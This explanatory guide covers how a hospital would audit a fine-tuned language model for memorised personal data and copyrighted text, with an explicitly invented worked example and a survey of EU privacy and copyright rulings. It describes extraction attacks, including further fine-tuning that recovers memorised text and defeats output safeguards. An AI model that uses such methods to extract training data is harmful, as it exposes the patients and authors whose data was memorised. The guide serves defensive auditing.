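Hospitals in the EU also have a legal reason to trace the model's origin. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) advises these authorities to consider whether an organisation deploying someone else's model checked that the developer had used personal data lawfully. The check should cover where the data came from and whether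 an authority or court has found an infringement. The board expects a more detailed check when deployment poses a greater risk to the people in the training data.

### Stating who will have access

The hospital could let clinicians prompt the model, let other departments fine-tune it further, or publish the weights. Publishing would help other hospitals that can't afford to train their own model, but the hospital could never withdraw copies that others had downloaded. Prompt-only access is the easiest to monitor and needs the least testing.

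The EDPB accepts that authorities may expect different levels of testing for a public model and one that only employees can use. It also wants organisations to consider unintended access, so a hospital that intends its model to be used only on ward terminals should also consider what a thief could do with the weights. The access statement fails if it omits anyone who can reach the model, such as a supplier whose support staff can copy the files.

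### Choosing test sets, controls and limits

The hospital needs separate test sets for pretraining passages, for people whose details were in the pretraining corpus, and for its own patient notes, each with a matching set of unseen records. If the model appears to recover unseen records nearly as often as seen ones, the test is mostly measuring guesses. A random sample of web passages estimates leakage across the whole corpus. A targeted sample, for example of people who share surnames with patients, is more likely to find the worst leaks but overstates the average rate. Both are worth running and reporting separately.

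No leakage rate is generally accepted as safe. A stricter limit catches more leaks but is more likely to reject a harmless model by chance. The limit should depend on the harm, so the hospital might tolerate a few recited software licences but no patient notes. It should apply to the upper end of the confidence interval instead of the measured rate, because a small test can find a low rate by chance even if the model leaks more often. The auditor should set the limit before seeing the results, since relaxing it afterwards would defeat its purpose.

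### Testing before and after

The tester gives the original and fine-tuned models the same prompts and the same number of attempts. The audit needs to test the models alone, to measure what fine-tuning changed, and also the complete system that clinicians will use, to find what they could see with its filters and retrieved documents in place. Testing only the complete system is not enough, because the hospital may later remove a filter.

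The staff who trained the model can test it cheaply and know where it is likely to fail, but they also want it to pass. An outside tester has less reason to be lenient but needs access to patient notes, which creates another privacy risk. As a compromise, the training team can run the tests on records that someone else chooses and keeps secret until training ends.

Two problems with an audit are easy to miss. The tester may have spent days improving prompts for the fine-tuned model and only minutes on the original, or the software may have counted blocked replies as containing no leaked data.

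### A worked audit

Suppose the hospital is in Dublin and many of its patients speak Polish. It has fine-tuned an aligned model whose developer published the pretraining corpus. **All figures in this example are invented.** Before testing, the hospital sets four limits:

- The fine-tuned model must write accurate summaries more often than the original.
- It must not reproduce more pretraining passages than the original.
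- It must not reproduce any of 3,000 training notes, each from a different patient.
- In each language group, the rate of correct email addresses, after subtracting guesses, must not rise by more than one percentage point. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval must meet this limit.

Clinicians review 1,000 summaries from each model and count a summary as accurate if it has no error or omission that could affect care. For the email test, the tester asks about 4,000 people in the corpus and 4,000 similar people who are not in it.

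| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate summaries | 81% | 89% |
| Pretraining passages reproduced, out of 5,000 | 60 | 35 |
| Training notes reproduced, out of 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct email addresses, people in the corpus | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Correct email addresses, people not in the corpus | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Difference between the two email rates | 0.2 points | 1.3 points |

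This model would have passed an audit that checked only accuracy, even one that checked each language separately, since its summaries were accurate 89% of the time for both English-speaking and Polish-speaking patients. It would also have passed the extraction test, because the number of passages it reproduced fell by 42%.

The total fell because the fine-tuned model no longer reproduces 45 of the original 60 passages, although it reproduces 20 new ones. The tester reads the new passages and finds that 18 come from public health leaflets and two from clinics' contact pages. Neither model reproduces any of 5,000 similar passages published after the training data ended.

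The email results show the problem, especially when the tester separates people by the language of the web page that gave their address.

| Language of the page | People in the corpus | Difference before | Correct after, in the corpus | Correct after, not in the corpus | Difference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3,000 | 0.2 points | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.4 points |
| Polish | 1,000 | 0.2 points | 5.2% | 1.2% | 4.0 points |

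The difference for English pages rose by 0.2 points, and the upper end of the confidence interval is just under one point. For Polish pages it rose by 3.8 points, with an interval from about 2.1 to 5.5, so the model fails. Guessing would explain about 12 of the 52 correct addresses in the Polish group, leaving about 40 that probably come from the corpus.

The hospital had left patients' and relatives' names in its notes. Many of the names are Polish, and Borkar and colleagues found that later training on text with similar names can make a model output email addresses it saw earlier. The hospital considers three responses. A filter that blocks email addresses would protect ward users within a day but leave the model unchanged. Replacing the names with placeholders and retraining would take longer but may remove the cause. Switching starting models would mean repeating the whole audit.

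The hospital adds the filter and retrains the model on notes without names. The tester then needs a new set of people to ask about, because the hospital changed the training in response to results on the first set. With 5,000 people in each Polish group, the retrained model without its filter gives correct addresses for 1.3% of those in the corpus and 0.9% of the others. This difference of 0.4 points is 0.2 points higher than the original model's, and the interval ends at about 0.75. Accuracy is 88%, one point lower than in the first version. The retrained model also meets the other limits, so the hospital approves it for clinicians who can only prompt it.

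### Training a copy further

The approval doesn't cover publishing the weights, because the tests so far show only what the model produces as it stands. If other people can train the model, the hospital also needs a recoverability test, in which the auditor trains a copy further and checks what memorized text it then produces. This applies whether they have the weights or only a fine-tuning interface, since Liu and colleagues recovered long passages from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through such interfaces.

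Outsiders may not need real records to do this, since Li and colleagues recovered addresses in *Sleeping Secrets* by fine-tuning on the models' own answers. The test has four steps:

1. Divide the records of interest into one part for training and another for testing, so that no person or document is in both. Add a set of unseen records as a control.
2. Copy both the original model and the hospital's model, and train each copy in the same way with the same computing budget.
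3. Test both copies on the held-back records and the controls.
4. Calculate how much more someone could recover from the hospital's model than from the original.

added recoverability = (T_h − C_h) − (T_o − C_o)

T is the share of held-back records that a further-trained copy reproduces, and C is the share of controls it reproduces. The subscript h stands for the hospital's model and o for the original.

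In the same invented example, after further training, the original model reproduces 6.0% of the held-back web passages and the hospital's model reproduces 5.6%. Neither model reproduces any of the controls, so the added recoverability is −0.4 points. Someone who can download the original would get no additional web text from the hospital's version.

The result is different for patient notes. An outsider wouldn't have real notes, so the auditor trains copies of the hospital's model and the original on made-up notes with the same layout. The hospital's model then reproduces passages from nine of the 3,000 real notes in the test, although it reproduced none before this training. The original reproduces none because its developer never had the notes. The hospital therefore keeps the weights private and protects them as carefully as the notes.

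The auditor has to choose between real and made-up records for the further training. Real records make the test more demanding, but most outsiders would have something closer to made-up ones. If the hospital can do only one run before publishing the weights, real records are the safer choice, because it can't know what an outsider may obtain later.

A higher result on the controls would suggest that the model has become better at guessing. If the further-trained copy writes nonsense, the auditor's training has damaged it, so a low result means little. Even a sound test tries only a few ways of training, so finding nothing doesn't prove that the records are gone.

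### When the provider does not disclose its corpus

A customer can't calculate an extraction rate for a pretraining corpus it can't see. It can't draw a random sample from the corpus, count how often a passage appeared there, or be sure that the people in a control group were absent from it. It also can't tell whether a correct phone number came from the pretraining corpus or from a later stage of the developer's training.

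The hospital can still compare the original and fine-tuned models on old web pages that the developer probably collected, including pages from the hospital's own website, with newer pages as controls. It can also try its fine-tuning recipe on a fully open model. These tests can find a leak, but a clean result is weaker evidence than it would be if the hospital knew what was in the pretraining corpus.

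The provider can do more, because it knows what is in the corpus. The hospital can ask it for:

- the date when the training data ends, and whether the developer removed duplicates and pages with a lot of personal information;
- extraction results for the base and aligned models, with the match length and number of attempts;
- a description of any output filter, and whether it also applies to fine-tuned models;
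- a test of the hospital's fine-tuned model against the corpus, which the provider could run without showing the text to the hospital.

The EDPB supports part of this request. It says a developer's records should ideally include what the developer told organisations deploying the model about protective measures and remaining risks, and reports of who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly. If a developer refuses to share any results, its model may still be safe, but the hospital can rely only on its own tests.

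System cards, in which developers report on their models' abilities and risks, are of limited help. A developer can't test every version that its customers will train, so its results describe its own models. Google's 2024 report on its first Gemma models, for example, gave memorisation results for the pretrained versions. Such results are more useful to the hospital than results for the aligned model alone, because alignment can stop a model from producing memorised text that it will produce again after fine-tuning.

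EU rules may give the hospital some further information. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's template for it includes the web domains that supplied the most text. The summary could show that a developer collected pages from a site, but not which pages. Developers who sign a separate, voluntary code of practice for these models, published in 2025, promise proportionate technical safeguards against output that unlawfully reproduces copyrighted training text. The code doesn't prescribe a particular memorisation test, so a developer's signature can't replace test results.

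The hospital is unlikely to take on a developer's duties. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, an organisation that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power the original training used. Fine-tuning on a few thousand notes uses a tiny fraction of that.

### Documenting the decision and testing again

The audit record should include the failed version as well as the approved one. In the worked example, the hospital removed names because of the first version's results, and a later team that didn't know this might put them back. The record should identify leaked items by number instead of copying them, since the copies could leak too.

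The hospital can keep the full report internal or publish a summary. A summary helps patients and other hospitals judge the decision, but detailed prompts and results could help an attacker. Publishing the leak rates without the prompts that produced the leaks is usually a reasonable balance.

The EDPB lists documents that authorities should ideally find for a model trained on personal data. They include any data protection impact assessment (a formal study of the risks to people), or the reasons for not doing one, and advice from the organisation's data protection officer. They also include records of the attacks the organisation considered, the measures it took for each data source, and the test results.

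Any change to the weights, including another round of fine-tuning on this year's notes, calls for a full audit. For a new system prompt or a different retrieval tool, a shorter test on a fixed set of records may be enough, provided the tester keeps some records in reserve and moves to the full audit if the results change. Wider access or a new kind of attack requires new tests even if the model stays the same. A hospital that uses a provider's hosted model should ask for a fixed version, because the provider could otherwise replace the model without the hospital noticing.

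### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so some developers would like to treat a trained model as anonymous even if its training data was not. Ireland's data protection authority asked the EDPB whether this is always correct. The board answered that it is not and that authorities must judge each model separately. A model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

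- that someone could extract personal data about that person directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether or not they meant to.

The assessment has to consider every means the organisation or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Relevant factors include the cost and time involved, the technology available, and other information that could help identify someone. The board also says the assessment must consider direct access to the model, so limiting what users see, for example with an output filter, isn't enough to make a model anonymous.

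The requirement covers every person in the data, so a low average isn't enough to meet it. The Dublin hospital's retrained model still gives about 20 more correct addresses for the 5,000 people in the Polish group than guessing would. The hospital should therefore assume that the model contains personal data, even though the model passed the audit. The hospital can still use it lawfully if it has a legal basis and meets the GDPR's other requirements.

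The board sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", and it warns that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks in that test. It also notes that a model may output inaccurate personal data because it infers some details statistically. Subtracting guesses is the right way to measure memorisation, but a confident wrong answer about a real person could still create a problem under the GDPR.

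If a developer broke the law in training a model, authorities can impose a fine or, where proportionate, order the developer to delete the dataset or the model. Claiming without evidence that a model is anonymous doesn't exempt it from their oversight. When the board issued the opinion, it was planning guidelines on anonymisation and on data scraping for generative AI. The board tells authorities to follow the most recent guidance, so the hospital should check for changes each time it repeats the audit.

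### Whether a model contains copies

Courts in Germany and England have disagreed on whether a model's weights can count as a copy of its training data under copyright law. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, in a case about song lyrics and ChatGPT. According to *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court was convinced that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics in reproducible form and held that this was a reproduction under copyright law. The court considered it irrelevant that the weights store the lyrics as probability values, because the lyrics can still be retrieved.

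Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court treated both the lyrics memorised in the model and the lyrics in its replies as reproductions. EU law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. In the court's view, this exception covered preparing the training data but not training the model. The court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany and held it liable for damages, the amount of which is still to be decided.

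The judgment is not final. Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at Munich's higher regional court, and *KI-Urteil* (2026), a German music news report, confirms that it was still under appeal at the end of July 2026. By then the same chamber had also ruled against Suno, which runs an AI music generator, in a case about six songs, but that ruling was not final either. According to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte*, the presiding judge said that copyright could not vanish between a song's use in training and its recognisable return in the output.

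The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). The judge found that the model's weights do not store the copyrighted works and are purely the product of patterns learned in training (quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory). The claim failed because Getty had to show that the model was an "infringing copy" under UK law.

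In a later decision in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point, calling it novel and important and accepting that reasonable lawyers might disagree. Getty was due to argue the point before the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The two cases involved different laws, models and kinds of work, so both outcomes could survive appeal. The Munich court inferred from the output that the lyrics were in the weights, while the High Court focused on how training produces the weights. Extraction results matter more under the Munich approach, and if a model starts outputting a text again after further training, that could help a claimant argue that the model had contained it all along.

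A model's output can also create legal liability, regardless of what its weights contain. Law360 reports in *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot reproduces news articles, though the advice does not bind the court.

OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models do not store copies of the information they learn from. Liu and colleagues argue that their fine-tuning results contradict such statements. They also say that recent US rulings in favour of AI companies relied partly on safeguards against reproducing protected text, and that fine-tuning can defeat these safeguards.

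If the Munich judgment stands, someone could argue that a German hospital storing an open-weight model is also storing copies of whatever the model has memorised. Filtering the model's output on the ward terminals would not rebut that argument. The hospital should ask a lawyer about this before it downloads the weights. Its audit report should state which passages the model reproduced, in which test and after how many attempts, but should not say whether the model "contains" copies.
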